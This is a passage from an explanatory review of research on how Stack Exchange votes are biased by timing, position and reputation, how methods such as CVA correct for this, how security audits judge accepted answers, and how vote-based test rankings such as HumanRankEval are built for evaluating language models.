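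Dev and colleagues used two instruments for early votes, the time between the question and the answer, and whether the answer came first, second or later. In the invented example, suppose that first and second answers are equally good on average, but first answers receive 4 early votes and 10 later ones, while second answers receive 2 and 9. Being first then brings two more early votes and one more later vote. If the extra early votes are the only reason for the extra later vote, each early vote produced half a later vote, not three.

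On a real page, extra early votes also move an answer up the list. Dev and colleagues therefore estimated the effects of early votes and position together, which requires at least two instruments. They defined the early period as the time until a question's answers had received 5% of their eventual votes, and repeated the analysis with thresholds up to 30%. The calculation has two stages:

1. Predict each answer's early votes and position from its posting time, its posting order and the author's record.
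2. Estimate how later votes depend on the predicted values, instead of the actual ones.

The predictions contain no information about the answer's text, so quality can distort the result only if it is related to posting time or order in a way that the author's record does not capture.

With the 5% threshold, the coefficients were:

| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, instruments | Position, ordinary regression | Position, instruments |
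|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

Ordinary regression overstated the influence of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. It understated the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9, though on Mathematics the two methods gave nearly the same result.

The positive sign of the position estimates is puzzling. Dev and colleagues number the top answer 1, so a positive coefficient should mean that answers lower on the page gain more later votes, the opposite of position bias. They may have reversed the scale before running the regression, but the article does not mention it. If they did not, the coefficient may reflect the question's popularity, which this part of the study does not control for. Only questions with many answers have answers in low positions, and those questions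 attract many votes.

Acceptance is another weak point. Early answers are more likely to be accepted, and at the time acceptance still pinned an answer to the top. Being early could therefore bring later votes through acceptance, which the method assumes does not happen. The researchers also inferred positions from scores alone, so they misplaced any pinned answer that did not have the highest score.

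These problems make it hard to measure herding. The instrumental-variable estimates suggest that early votes affect later ones even after allowing for position, while the 2018 experiment found no effect from the displayed score. Real voters may pay more attention to scores than paid workers do, or the estimates from the three sites may include some of the effect of acceptance.

### Estimating the effect of reputation

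To study reputation, Dev and colleagues needed a variable that raises an author's standing without reflecting skill. They chose the popularity of the questions the author had answered before, measured by views, favourites, votes, comments and number of answers. Two equally able people can earn very different reputations if one happens to answer much more popular questions. The researchers rejected the number of answers an author had written, since practice could improve the next answer. They also controlled for the popularity of the current question.

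Ordinary regression understated the effect of gold badges, the site's rarest awards, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. On Mathematics, the coefficient was 0.113 with ordinary regression and 0.179 after correction. The researchers added 1 to both badge counts and scores and took logarithms, so for answers with positive scores, going from no gold badge to one raises the score plus 1 by about 13%, compared with the 8% implied by ordinary regression. The coefficients for silver and bronze badges on Mathematics hardly changed, and those for the total score of an author's earlier posts were small with either method.

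Dev and colleagues' method does not establish their conclusion that badges influence voters more than reputation points, and gold badges most of all. Answering popular questions earns an author points and bronze, silver and gold badges together, but the researchers estimated the effect of each in a separate model, so they attributed the whole effect to a single award each time. Since gold badges are rare, answering popular questions probably changes their number least, and dividing the same gain in votes by a smaller change gives a larger coefficient.

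The ranges also differ, since few people have many gold badges but the total score of a user's posts can easily grow a hundredfold. On Mathematics, where the coefficient is 0.055, an increase in total score from 100 to 10,000 raises the score plus 1 by about 29%, more than a first gold badge does. The study is better evidence that an author's overall standing attracts votes than that any particular badge does.

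This result does not necessarily conflict with the study of 250 communities, where reputation hardly mattered, because that regression also included the answer's current score and position. If a well-known author attracts the first few votes and those votes move the answer up the page, the regression attributes the later votes to position.

### Correcting individual answers

*Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (Liu, Wang and Lee, 2025) introduces a method, CVA, intended to correct the ranks of individual answers, which a site's average bias is not enough to do. CVA estimates how people would have voted on an answer if it had appeared at other ranks and with other earlier votes.

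The method starts with the probability that a vote on an answer is an upvote and not a downvote:

P(upvote) = sigmoid(q + λR + νL + β / (1 + D))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% for zero, more for positive numbers and less for negative ones. The terms inside it are:

- **q**, the quality of the answer, which the method has to estimate.
- **R**, the share of upvotes among the answer's earlier votes. The coefficient λ measures herding across the site.
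- **L**, the answer's length relative to the other answers. Its coefficient ν can differ from question to question, because long answers may be welcome on one and unwelcome on another.
- **D**, the display rank, with 1 at the top. The coefficient β measures position bias across the site, so the top answer gets a bonus of β/2, the second β/3 and the ninth β/10.

Liu and colleagues choose the values that make the recorded votes most probable, with a penalty for large values. Without the penalty, the estimated quality of an answer with only upvotes would be infinite.

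They then average the probability of an upvote over different ranks and vote histories. Suppose that an answer has a quality of 0.5 and average length (L = 0), that λ is 1, and that β is 0.6. At rank 1, with 80% upvotes so far, its chance of another upvote is sigmoid(0.5 + 0.8 + 0.3), or 83%. At rank 3, with 50% upvotes so far, it is sigmoid(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.15), or 76%. If these were the only two situations and equally common, the adjusted probability would be just under 80%. The real calculation uses the ranks and vote histories found across the site's questions, and adds up the averages over successive votes. This removes the advantage an answer gained from being shown at the top.

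The paper illustrates the position adjustment with two answers to one question. They have equal scores, with three upvotes each, but answer A is always in first position and answer B in second. The method ignores each answer's first vote, because no earlier votes could have influenced it, which leaves two upvotes each. The example does not consider the answers' lengths.

With a β of 0.6, A's bonus for position would be 0.3 and B's 0.2. If the other terms added up to 1 for both answers, the probability of an upvote would be sigmoid(1.3) = 78.6% for A and sigmoid(1.2) = 76.9% for B. Because B's upvotes are slightly less likely, it takes a slightly higher quality to explain them. Liu and colleagues report estimates of 0.486 for B and 0.466 for A, which moves B ahead. If all the votes are downvotes, the order reverses, with B at −0.486 and A at −0.467. The example confirms that the adjustment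 goes in the intended direction, but the votes are invented and there is no true quality to compare the estimates with.

### The Chinese Voting Process

CVA builds on the Chinese Voting Process (CVP), which Lee, Jin and Mimno (2016) introduced in *Beyond Exchangeability*. The name comes from the Chinese restaurant process, a model in which new customers prefer tables that are already crowded. In CVP, a reader first selects an existing answer, more likely one near the top, or writes a new one. The reader then votes it up or down, with a probability that depends on its quality, relative length and earlier votes.

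Both models account for the order in which votes arrived. Suppose one answer receives three upvotes followed by three downvotes, and another receives alternating upvotes and downvotes. Both end with a score of zero. In CVP, the first answer's estimated quality rises to 0.574 after its third upvote, falls to 0.237 with the first downvote, and ends at −0.175, while the alternating answer ends at −0.166. A downvote counts for more when it follows a clear majority of upvotes, because the voter had to go against that majority. CVA also rates the first answer lower, with a larger gap (−0.146 compared with −0.118).

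The models treat display rank differently. Lee and colleagues estimate the selection and voting phases separately, so rank affects which answer a reader selects but does not directly affect the estimate of quality. In CVA, rank enters the voting equation and affects that estimate.

That change leaves much of position bias uncorrected, because the bias largely determines how many people vote on an answer, while the CVA equation describes only whether they vote up or down. Lee and colleagues found that upvotes dominate in every community, so the direction of a vote usually carries little information.

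The number of votes still affects the result, because the penalty holds the quality estimate down when there are few votes. If an answer has n upvotes and no downvotes, and the equation has no other terms, the best estimate satisfies q = n × (1 − sigmoid(q)). This gives a q of 0.67 with 2 upvotes and 2.13 with 20. Two equally good answers could receive these numbers of votes because ten times as many readers reached the one at the top. The position term can narrow the gap between their estimates, but Liu and colleagues fit it to the direction of votes, not their number.

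A fuller correction would divide an answer's votes by the number of people who read it. The archive does not record people who read an answer without voting, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. A site could roughly count each answer's readers by recording how far down the page each visitor scrolls.

### How well the corrections work

Liu and colleagues first tested CVA on semi-synthetic data. They kept the number of questions and the relative lengths of answers from real communities, but drew each answer's true quality at random. Simulated readers were less likely to select answers displayed lower down, and voted up or down on those they selected according to the CVA equation. The researchers could then compare each ranking with the true one.

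There is no true ranking for real votes, so the study used two substitutes: the sentiment of the comments under an answer, from negative to positive, and a helpfulness score from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The data came from the 120 largest communities and included only questions with at least five answers besides the accepted one.

The paper gives Kendall correlations for eight communities. Their averages are:

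| Reference | Score | CVP | CVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality in semi-synthetic data | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Comment sentiment | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o's helpfulness score | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

If there are no ties, the first row means that raw scores put 68% of pairs in the right order and CVA puts 72% in the right order. CVP already achieved most of this improvement. In the individual communities, CVA added a further 0.001 to 0.014 to the correlation.

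This test favours CVA because the simulated readers vote according to its equation. It shows that the method can recover qualities when its assumptions are true, but not that real readers behave this way. Even then, more than a quarter of the pairs remained in the wrong order, and the limited number of votes probably explains much of this.

On real data, the correlations with GPT-4o imply that raw scores agree with it on about 56% of pairs and CVA on about 59%. The largest gain was on the Politics site, where the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.26. The improvement over raw scores was statistically significant in three of the eight communities. The paper does not report a significance test of CVA against CVP. On the discussion site for Code Golf, a community for programming puzzles, raw scores did better than CVA on both substitutes.

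CVA agreed with GPT-4o better than raw scores did in 97 of the 120 communities, better than CVP did in 110, and better than both in 90. The correction thus usually moves the ranking closer to GPT-4o's judgments, but only slightly.

### Testing the assumptions

For CVA to isolate quality, the model has to include everything that affects both an answer's circumstances and the next vote. Besides quality, the only such factor it includes is relative length. It omits author reputation, which can move an answer up the page and also attract the next vote. If it does, votes due to an author's fame may be counted as evidence of quality. Liu and colleagues say others could add reputation, images or code to the equation.

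Earlier votes are also a doubtful measure of herding. An answer may have 90% upvotes because it is good, and the next reader may upvote it for the same reason without noticing the score. The model includes a separate quality term for each answer, but when an answer has few votes, the penalty keeps that term close to zero. The herding term can then include some of the effect of quality on votes, and correcting for herding would remove that part of the effect too.

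The GPT-4o test does not settle these questions. The researchers gave the model each answer with four of its comments and told it to consider all the comments. The same prompt asked for the sentiment of each comment and the helpfulness of the answer, so these two proxies for quality are not independent. Commenters saw the answer's score and position on the ordinary page. If popularity influenced their comments, it could also influence GPT-4o's judgment of helpfulness through those comments.

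Comments can also be a poor guide to quality. In the paper's sample prompt, someone asks for a book on Lie groups, and the answer recommends several sources. Most of the comments add other books or lecture notes, so their tone is almost no evidence of whether the original recommendations were good.

GPT-4o may itself be biased, for example toward longer answers, and its training data may have included the original pages, as GPT-4.1's evidently did. Liu and colleagues justify using it by citing good results on a test of factual questions. Those results are weak evidence that it can judge a political argument or a choice of textbook, and the comparison with human evaluation is left to future work.

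A researcher could keep the cost of such a comparison down by asking independent judges about only the pairs of answers that CVA and the raw scores order differently. A judge's opinion on any other pair cannot favour one method over the other. The judges would not see the comments, and the researcher would count how often they agree with CVA's ranking.

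## Checking whether popular and accepted answers are correct

Even without position bias and herding, votes would only reflect what readers noticed, so someone has to check the answers directly. Much of this checking has focused on code security, where an expert or a program can look for known faults.

### How a wrong answer earns and keeps votes

Some code fails only under conditions that most readers never encounter. *Towards Better Answers* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer from August 2014 that showed how to list the topics in an Amazon notification service. The code worked for accounts with up to 100 topics but looped forever for those with more. Nobody noticed the fault until July 2015, after thousands of visits. A reader with few topics could have tested the code, seen it work and upvoted the answer.

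Security faults are even harder to notice, because insecure code usually does what the reader wanted. For example, encrypted text looks just as scrambled when the key is written in the code as when it is kept secret.

Answers also keep their votes after the software they describe becomes outdated, because Stack Overflow locks each vote within minutes unless someone edits the answer. If an obsolete answer has 1,000 points and gains no more, a modern replacement that starts at zero and gains 50 points a year needs 20 years to catch up.

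Comments often contain the correction, but answerers seldom act on them. Mai and colleagues cite a finding that only 4.6% of answers are edited after a comment. One commenter pointed out that an answer used a Java method that had been obsolete for over a decade. Another answer, whose snippet had more than 1,000 votes, used a poorly chosen data structure for over eight years before it was changed. That code worked, so the answer could have been better but wasn't wrong. Mai and colleagues also built a tool that turns comments into edits, and submitted 50 of its edits to Stack Overflow. The site's maintainers accepted 21, so a good share of the ignored comments contained usable improvements.

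Readers reward clarity as well as correctness. In *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow*, Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025) had 91 people rate code on an imitation of Stack Overflow. Participants found code with explanatory comments more helpful than code without them, although comments do not change what a program does. A clear explanation deserves credit, but it can also raise the score of a wrong answer. A good joke can also raise the score, and it may attract votes from people who never had the problem.

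### An audit of encryption code

*Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2024) checked posts about Java encryption that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. Firouzi and Ghafari treated a question and its accepted answer, if it had one, as a single post. They selected 400 of 3,426 such posts: 40% from 2020 to 2023, 30% with the highest scores, and 30% at random. Two people with practical knowledge of cryptography compared each post with 13 security rules, and a third settled their disagreements.

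They found violations in 327 of the 400 posts (82%). Only 32 of the 251 posts with an accepted answer had none.

These figures may overstate the problems in the answers, for two reasons. A violation counted whether it appeared in the question or in the accepted answer, so a post could fail because of the asker's own code. The rules were also strict enough to prohibit every use of CBC, a common way of encrypting a message block by block. CBC is dangerous when an attacker can send altered messages to a server and see how it responds, but it can be acceptable when the program also checks for tampering. ECB, an older method that turns identical blocks into identical output and so reveals patterns, is much harder to justify. CBC and ECB were the most common violations, followed by keys written directly into the code.

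The audit is therefore good evidence that encryption code in accepted answers often departs from expert advice, but weaker evidence of how often an attacker could break that code.

The askers often judged answers by something other than security. Security came up in only 109 of the 400 posts, while 214 involved trouble setting up keys or other starting values. Someone whose program stops with an error will probably accept the answer that makes it run.

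### Why audits find such different error rates

Other audits report far lower rates. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six earlier security studies with a newer copy of the Stack Overflow archive. The original study of Python code had found insecure code in 9.8% of accepted answers, and the replication found it in 2.2%. The six studies differed in what they examined and how:

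| Code examined | Method of finding problems | Result with newer data |
|---|---|---|
| C and C++, at least 5 lines | Standard code-checking program | Changed |
| C and C++, first and last versions | Changes in code and nearby text | Changed |
| Python, from answers credited in GitHub projects | Search for text patterns | Changed |
| JavaScript, at least 10 lines | Standard code-checking program | Changed |
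| Java encryption code (two studies) | Trained classifier | Stable |

Much of the gap between 82% and 2.2% is probably due to topic. Every post in the encryption audit used an encryption function and so could break a rule for using it, while much ordinary Python code has no security role. The choice of snippets also matters, because a minimum length selects longer code, which has more room for a fault.

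The detection method also affects the rate. A text search finds only the patterns on its list and can flag a harmless use of a listed function. An expert can recognise more kinds of fault, but decides what counts as a fault by a personal or published standard, as with CBC.

Later edits can change the result even when the method stays the same. In one of Jallow and Bugiel's examples, a C snippet from January 2013 left two files open and failed to release some memory. It was unchanged in December 2018, when the original researchers collected their data, but by July 2020 an edit had fixed both file errors. The share of insecure code can also fall because people add many harmless snippets. The drop from 9.8% to 2.2% does not by itself show which of these happened, or that voters got better at spotting insecure code. In C and C++, the share of vulnerable snippets went up.

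Edits also make it harder to compare votes with correctness, because votes cast before an edit were for the old code, while an audit of the current page checks the new code. Only four of the 42 security studies that Jallow and Bugiel reviewed accounted for such edits.

Jallow and Bugiel suggest that the Java encryption results stayed stable because few people have the expertise to find and fix these faults. If so, votes are also a poor guide to the quality of Java encryption answers, because few voters would recognise a fault and vote against it.

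### Do better answers get higher scores?

To tell whether votes help readers avoid errors, we need to compare the error rate among popular answers with the rate among lower-ranked ones. Suppose that 20% of the top answers on a site are insecure. Choosing a top answer reduces the risk of insecure advice if 40% of the lower-ranked answers are insecure, but increases it if only 10% are.

Firouzi and Ghafari found violations in 82% of the posts in their sample, which they checked by hand, and in 92% of all 3,426 posts, which they searched automatically. The sample had a higher average score (5 compared with 2), but they had also deliberately included more recent posts in it, and these use safer settings more often. Either the choice of posts or the checking method could explain the sample's lower violation rate.

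In *How Reliable Is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) labelled 785 answers with security-related Java code as secure and 644 as insecure. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones.

Part of this difference comes from popularity, because the insecure answers also had about twice as many views (36,508 compared with 18,713). Dividing average score by average views gives 0.38 points per thousand views for insecure answers and 0.27 for secure ones, so views do not explain the whole difference. Age may explain some of the rest. The study is strong evidence that a high score does not identify secure code across the site. It is weaker evidence about vote ranks, which depend on how the scores of secure and insecure answers compare on the same page.

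A researcher could test whether votes favor secure answers by collecting questions with at least one secure and one insecure answer and calculating how often the secure one scores higher. A similar test would work for obsolete answers. The public archive gives the date of each vote, so the researcher could count only votes cast after the software changed and both the obsolete and updated answers were available. This would keep the old answer's earlier votes from obscuring readers' current preferences.

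### Predicting votes with programs, criteria and a trained model

Security is only one aspect of quality. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, investigated what makes answers popular or accepted more generally. For Stack Overflow and Mathematics Stack Exchange, they compared three ways of predicting the community's preference:

1. Programs that measure properties of the text.
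2. The same programs plus written criteria, such as "every inference warranted, no jumps". Language models proposed many of the criteria, and an LLM judge scored each answer against them.
3. A language model trained on the answers and the community's preferences, with the program and criterion scores as additional input where they helped.

They also collected votes from Law Stack Exchange, but did not fit models to them, so the study has no result for legal answers.

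The researchers report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen preferred answer a higher value than a randomly chosen answer from the other group. Guessing gives 0.5. Unlike the agreement rate, AUC mostly compares answers to different questions, but for acceptance on Stack Overflow, the criteria did about as well when the researchers compared only answers to the same question.

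| Preference | Programs | Programs and criteria | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, accepted | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 |
| Stack Overflow, votes | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 |
| Mathematics, accepted | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 |
| Mathematics, votes | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 |

The share of predictable preference that the criteria capture is their AUC minus 0.5, divided by the trained model's AUC minus 0.5. For Stack Overflow votes this is 0.210 / 0.228, or 92%. The share is 88% for acceptance on Stack Overflow, 92% for acceptance on Mathematics and 74% for votes on Mathematics. Programs alone capture between 40% and 63%. These are shares of what the trained model could predict, and its best AUC, 0.764, is far from perfect.

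On these sites, the programs measured surface features such as length, structure and readability, so their success does not show that voters reward correct answers. Spangher and colleagues also built programs that check the correctness of Mathematics answers, but these reached only 0.512 for acceptance and 0.511 for votes, hardly better than guessing. The 0.591 and 0.575 in the table are therefore no evidence of correctness. The low scores also don't show that voters ignore mathematical errors, because a program can check little of an informal proof.

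The written criteria come closer to checking correctness, because several of the strongest for Mathematics concern rigour and hidden assumptions. Voters and askers therefore seem to prefer answers that look rigorous to a language model, but it would take a separate check to establish whether those answers are correct.

### Is the trained model's advantage quality?

A trained model can learn anything that correlates with high scores, including things unrelated to the answer's quality. Spangher and colleagues found strong signals of this kind on Mathematics. In 411,604 pairs of answers to the same question, the earlier answer had the higher score 67% of the time, while the longer answer had the higher score only 53% of the time. In an early version of the data, a simple model that read only the question reached an AUC of 0.65.

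The researchers rebalanced the data by time period and by how strongly the question's wording predicted a popular answer. The question-only model's score then fell to 0.47, about the level of guessing, while a model that read only the answer scored 0.62. Words such as "edit" and "added" still predicted popularity, perhaps because writers keep improving answers that attract attention.

The researchers also subtracted the influence of 36 signals from the trained model's predictions. The strongest signals were the answer's position, the number of answers and whether the answer came first. The model's AUC for acceptance fell from 0.644 to 0.579. For votes, the AUC of a text-only version fell from 0.654 to 0.578. Both reduced AUCs are below those of the written criteria in the table, but the criteria's AUCs were calculated without this subtraction.

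The model's advantage may still be real despite this drop. If better answers tend to rise to the top, subtracting the effect of position also removes some of the effect of quality. Spangher and colleagues therefore treat the test as uninformative about the advantage. Part of the drop for acceptance was also statistical noise, since shuffled signals produced about a quarter of it. They produced none of the drop for votes.

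They do not report the same subtraction for votes or acceptance on Stack Overflow, but they do report a related test for bounties, which are reputation points a user offers for a good answer. After allowing for the criteria and the known signals, the trained model still improved the AUC by 0.006 on Stack Overflow and 0.013 on Mathematics. Both gains are small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

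Some of what the criteria miss on Mathematics seems to be local custom. Among well-received answers that the trained model predicted much better than the criteria did, about 60% were hints that left the rest to the asker, compared with 20% of similar answers that both methods predicted well. The community apparently values some hints that would score poorly on completeness, perhaps because many askers are students. A hint may serve a student better than a full solution, but this preference has little to do with which answer is more correct.

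### Usefulness and correctness

Defenders of votes can reply that voters were never asked to judge whether answers were correct, since Stack Overflow's upvote button is labelled "This answer is useful". On this view, voters are right to reward a well-chosen hint or clearly explained code, and an audit that counts violations of security rules measures something other than usefulness.

The reply works best when readers quickly discover whether an answer is good. If code does not run, it is neither correct nor useful, and the reader knows within minutes. Correctness and usefulness can differ when the fault appears later or harms someone else. A developer with a deadline may find an answer with a hard-coded key very useful, but the people whose data the program stores would disagree. Readers also do not always keep the distinction in mind. Figl and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers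 often chose code by its score and acceptance without considering its security.

Votes are also an imperfect measure of usefulness because an answer's position affects its votes, so two equally helpful answers can end up with different vote ranks. In Figl and colleagues' experiment, neither an answer's position nor its displayed score had a significant effect on how helpful people found it, though with 91 participants, the study could have missed a small effect.

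Whether votes are enough depends on the purpose of the evaluation. For predicting which answer a site's users will upvote, votes are the right reference, and their biases are part of what is being predicted. For finding answers that readers consider helpful, votes are reasonable evidence once the researcher has accounted for position and timing. Votes are not enough to establish that code is secure, that a method still works or that a proof is valid, which requires tests, current documentation or experts.

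Many evaluations need both correctness checks and votes, because a good answer should be correct and easy to use. A researcher can first remove the answers that fail a correctness check, then use votes to compare the rest. A quality measure is then not penalized for ranking a popular but insecure answer low, and votes still provide information about clarity and convenience, which readers can judge better than correctness.

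## Building a test ranking from votes

To build a test from votes, a researcher has to turn the site's archive into a fixed set of questions, each with several answers sorted by score. Every selection rule makes the ranking cleaner in some way but less typical of the site. Gritta, Lampouras and Iacobacci (2024) explain most of the rules they used to build *HumanRankEval*, a test set of 7,000 questions with four answers each, so it makes a good worked example. They built it to evaluate language models as conversational assistants. A model scores well if it assigns higher probability to the answers with more votes.

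### Sites and number of answers

Gritta and colleagues took 500 questions from each of 14 topics, four of them programming languages from Stack Overflow and the rest from other Stack Exchange sites. They favoured subjects with fairly objective answers, such as physics and statistics, because they expected users to agree on what makes a good answer. This excludes questions that depend on taste or circumstances, so good results may not carry over to advice on parenting or careers.

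Topics are equal in size so that programming doesn't dominate the average, but some small sites had fewer than 500 questions that met the other rules. One "topic" therefore combines 11 sites, six about languages and five about sciences and engineering. If a quality measure worked well for French but failed for chemistry, the topic's average would not show the difference.

The test uses only questions with at least four answers and keeps the top four. This gives six pairs per question, compared with one pair if only two answers were used. But questions that attract four answers tend to be broad or popular, so specialised questions with one correct answer rarely qualify. Keeping the top four also removes the worst answers from questions with many answers, so the test cannot show whether a measure recognises a bad answer.

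Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, found a weakness that such a test would miss. They trained a small language model on Stack Exchange votes, then had it rank the real answers to a question mixed with about 40 answers to related questions. They scored each ranking by the position of the top-voted answer, giving 1 for first place, 0.5 for second, 0.33 for third and so on. The average score was 0.31, and it rose to 0.64 when they added off-topic answers to the training data. The first model had been trained only to compare answers that addressed the question, so it had not learned to detect those that didn't.

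Using every answer on a page gives too much weight to questions with many answers. A question with 20 answers has 190 pairs, so it would count 190 times as much as a question with two answers, which has only one pair. *StackExchange Paired*, a public dataset for training models on votes, limits each question to 10 pairs. Averaging one coefficient per question, as Gritta and colleagues did, gives every question equal weight.

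They also limited each question and answer to a combined 4,000 characters so that the pair would fit in models with short context windows. This limit is unnecessary for current models, and it removes some of the most thorough answers.

### Minimum votes

HumanRankEval requires at least 40 votes per question and five per answer to make its rankings more reliable, but the rule works less well for individual pairs of answers. A question whose answers have 22, 7, 6 and 5 votes just meets both limits, yet one or two more voters could reorder the last three. The limits also apply to scores, which don't show how many people voted because downvotes cancel upvotes.

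Vote minimums favour old, popular questions and remove answers that readers disliked or ignored. The four remaining answers all have some support, so they are harder to tell apart. A measure may therefore agree with votes less often on this set than on ordinary pages, even though the votes are more reliable.

The questions received over 700,000 votes, about 100 each. Gritta and colleagues estimate that more than 100,000 "domain experts and enthusiasts" cast them, assuming the same proportion of unique users as in a dataset of chatbot conversations. Neither the number of voters nor their expertise comes from the archive. Many of the voters may have been ordinary users, since the threshold for upvoting is low.

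### Ties and small gaps

When several answers to a question had the same number of votes, the researchers kept the first and dropped the others. This gives every remaining answer its own rank, but it makes voters look more decisive than they were. Suppose six answers have scores of 50, 20, 20, 12, 12 and 7. Dropping ties before choosing the top four leaves the answers with scores of 50, 20, 12 and 7. The answer now ranked fourth was originally sixth, and the two ties are lost. Keeping the ties and using a version of Kendall's coefficient that adjusts for them would preserve this information.

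In HumanRankEval, average votes roughly halve from one rank to the next, but this is no evidence that the answers differ in quality, because sorting random numbers produces a similar pattern. For example, quality might have no influence, with each answer's votes drawn at random from an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a few large ones. With an average of 24 votes per answer, four sorted answers would then average 50, 26, 14 and 6 votes.

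Dropping ties still leaves pairs of answers with close vote counts, such as 21 and 20, whose order is mostly luck. Requiring a minimum gap in votes removes these pairs. Researchers who train models on votes have used several versions of this rule.

For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) built 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange. They scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, and added 1 if the asker had accepted it. Answers with negative counts scored −1. They paired only answers with different scores. Rounding groups answers with 5 to 10, 11 to 21 and 22 to 44 upvotes, so an answer with 11 upvotes ties with one that has 21 but beats one that has 10. Acceptance is worth about as much as doubling the votes. For example, an accepted answer with 15 upvotes beats an unaccepted one with 20 and ties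 with an unaccepted one with 40.

Rosset and colleagues kept questions on which at least one answer had 30% more upvotes than another. During training, they also required a larger difference between the model's scores for two answers when the ratio of their votes was larger. The required difference was the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, so it was about 0.3 when one answer had twice as many votes as the other and 1 when it had ten times as many.

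A ratio doesn't reflect the number of votes behind it. If 15 voters chose at random between two equally good answers, the difference in votes would have a standard deviation of √15, or 3.9. A result of 10 to 5 could therefore easily happen by chance, while 200 to 100 could not, although both ratios are 2. A better rule might require a gap of at least twice the square root of the pair's total votes. Under this rule, 10 to 5 and 20 to 10 fail, but 40 to 20 passes.

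Any minimum vote gap raises the agreement rate by removing pairs with similar vote counts, so results from test sets with different rules aren't comparable. It also favours answers that gained a large lead through their position or early votes. A researcher can report agreement separately for small, medium and large gaps instead of choosing one cutoff. Stanford recommends this for its own dataset of votes.

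### Posting time

Neither HumanRankEval nor Anthropic's dataset has a rule about when answers were posted, so an answer from 2010 can outrank one from 2018 because it had eight more years to collect votes.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2023) does have such a rule. It contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 question-and-answer forums on Reddit, and in each pair, the comment with the higher score is the later one. If the earlier comment leads, its lead may come from longer exposure. If the later one leads, it has overcome that disadvantage. (One line in the dataset's description gives the opposite rule, but the rest of the description and the data fields agree with this one.)

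This can make the labels more accurate, at a considerable cost in data. In Spangher and colleagues' pairs from Mathematics, the earlier answer had the higher score 67% of the time, so the rule would discard about two-thirds of them. To see the possible gain, suppose that the earlier and later answers are equally likely to be better. The better answer gets the higher score 90% of the time when it is earlier, but only 56% of the time when it is later. These invented rates reproduce the observed 67%:

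- **All pairs.** The better answer has the higher score in (90% + 56%) / 2 = 73% of pairs.
- **Only pairs in which the later answer leads.** The better answer has the higher score in 56 / (56 + 10) = 85% of pairs.

In the remaining pairs, however, the later answer always wins, so a measure could rank every pair correctly just by detecting which answer came later. Clues may include mentions or corrections of earlier answers and references to newer software. A researcher can check for this by testing whether the measure also ranks later answers higher in pairs with equal vote scores.

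A milder rule compares only answers posted within a short time of each other, such as a day. This reduces the earlier answer's head start without deciding in advance which answer wins, but it excludes answers written years later because the old ones had become obsolete. Another option is to count only votes cast after both answers were available. The earlier answer may still have had a better position by then, and correcting for that requires a model of how readers vote, such as CVA.

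The rule doesn't correct for herding either. Stanford's researchers acknowledge that Reddit users can see comment scores, so the recorded preferences may differ from those of people who voted independently.

### Raw votes, logarithms or ranks

The last choice is which numbers to compare with the quality measure. Comparing answers to different questions requires an adjustment for popularity. *Rank over Class* (Atapour-Abarghouei, Bonner and McGough, 2020) divided each answer's votes by the votes for its question. But a question's votes measure interest in the question, not how many people read each answer.

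Some sites rank answers by the share of their votes that are positive, with a penalty for having few votes. According to Cao (2018), in *Improved Online Wilson Score Interval Method for Community Answer Quality Ranking*, the usual method sorts answers by the lower end of a confidence interval for that share. An answer with 10 upvotes and no downvotes gets 72%, while one with 60 upvotes and 50 downvotes gets 45%, although both have a net score of 10. Cao objects that the method ranks controversial answers lower, though some are helpful, and may encourage bland ones. On Stack Exchange, where most votes are upvotes, the share also separates most answers poorly.

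Within one question, the main options are raw votes, their logarithms and ranks. Suppose four answers have 80, 40, 20 and 10 votes, and a quality measure gives them equally spaced values. The table shows the effect of swapping two neighbouring answers in the measure's order.

| Order given by the measure | Pearson, raw votes | Pearson, log votes | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as voters | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
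| Top two swapped | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Middle two swapped | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bottom two swapped | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Suppose four answers have 80, 40, 20 and 10 votes. With raw votes, a mistake about the top two counts four times as much as one about the bottom two, because the gap is 40 votes instead of 10. Logarithms make the three gaps equal, so here they give the same results as ranks. Real votes rarely halve exactly, though, and logarithms, unlike ranks, give more weight to a pair with 80 and 10 votes than to one with 21 and 20.

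### How HumanRankEval scores a language model

HumanRankEval doesn't require the model to write anything. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to each token given everything before it. Gritta and colleagues give it the question followed by one of the human answers, add up the logarithms of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and divide by the answer's length in characters:

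normalised log-likelihood = (sum of log probabilities of the answer's tokens) / (number of characters in the answer)

Dividing the sum of log-probabilities by the answer's length matters because every extra token makes the sum more negative. If a 200-character answer has a sum of −100 and a 600-character answer has a sum of −240, the short answer looks more probable by sum, but the long one looks more probable per character (−0.40 versus −0.50). Length is measured in characters because models split text into tokens differently.

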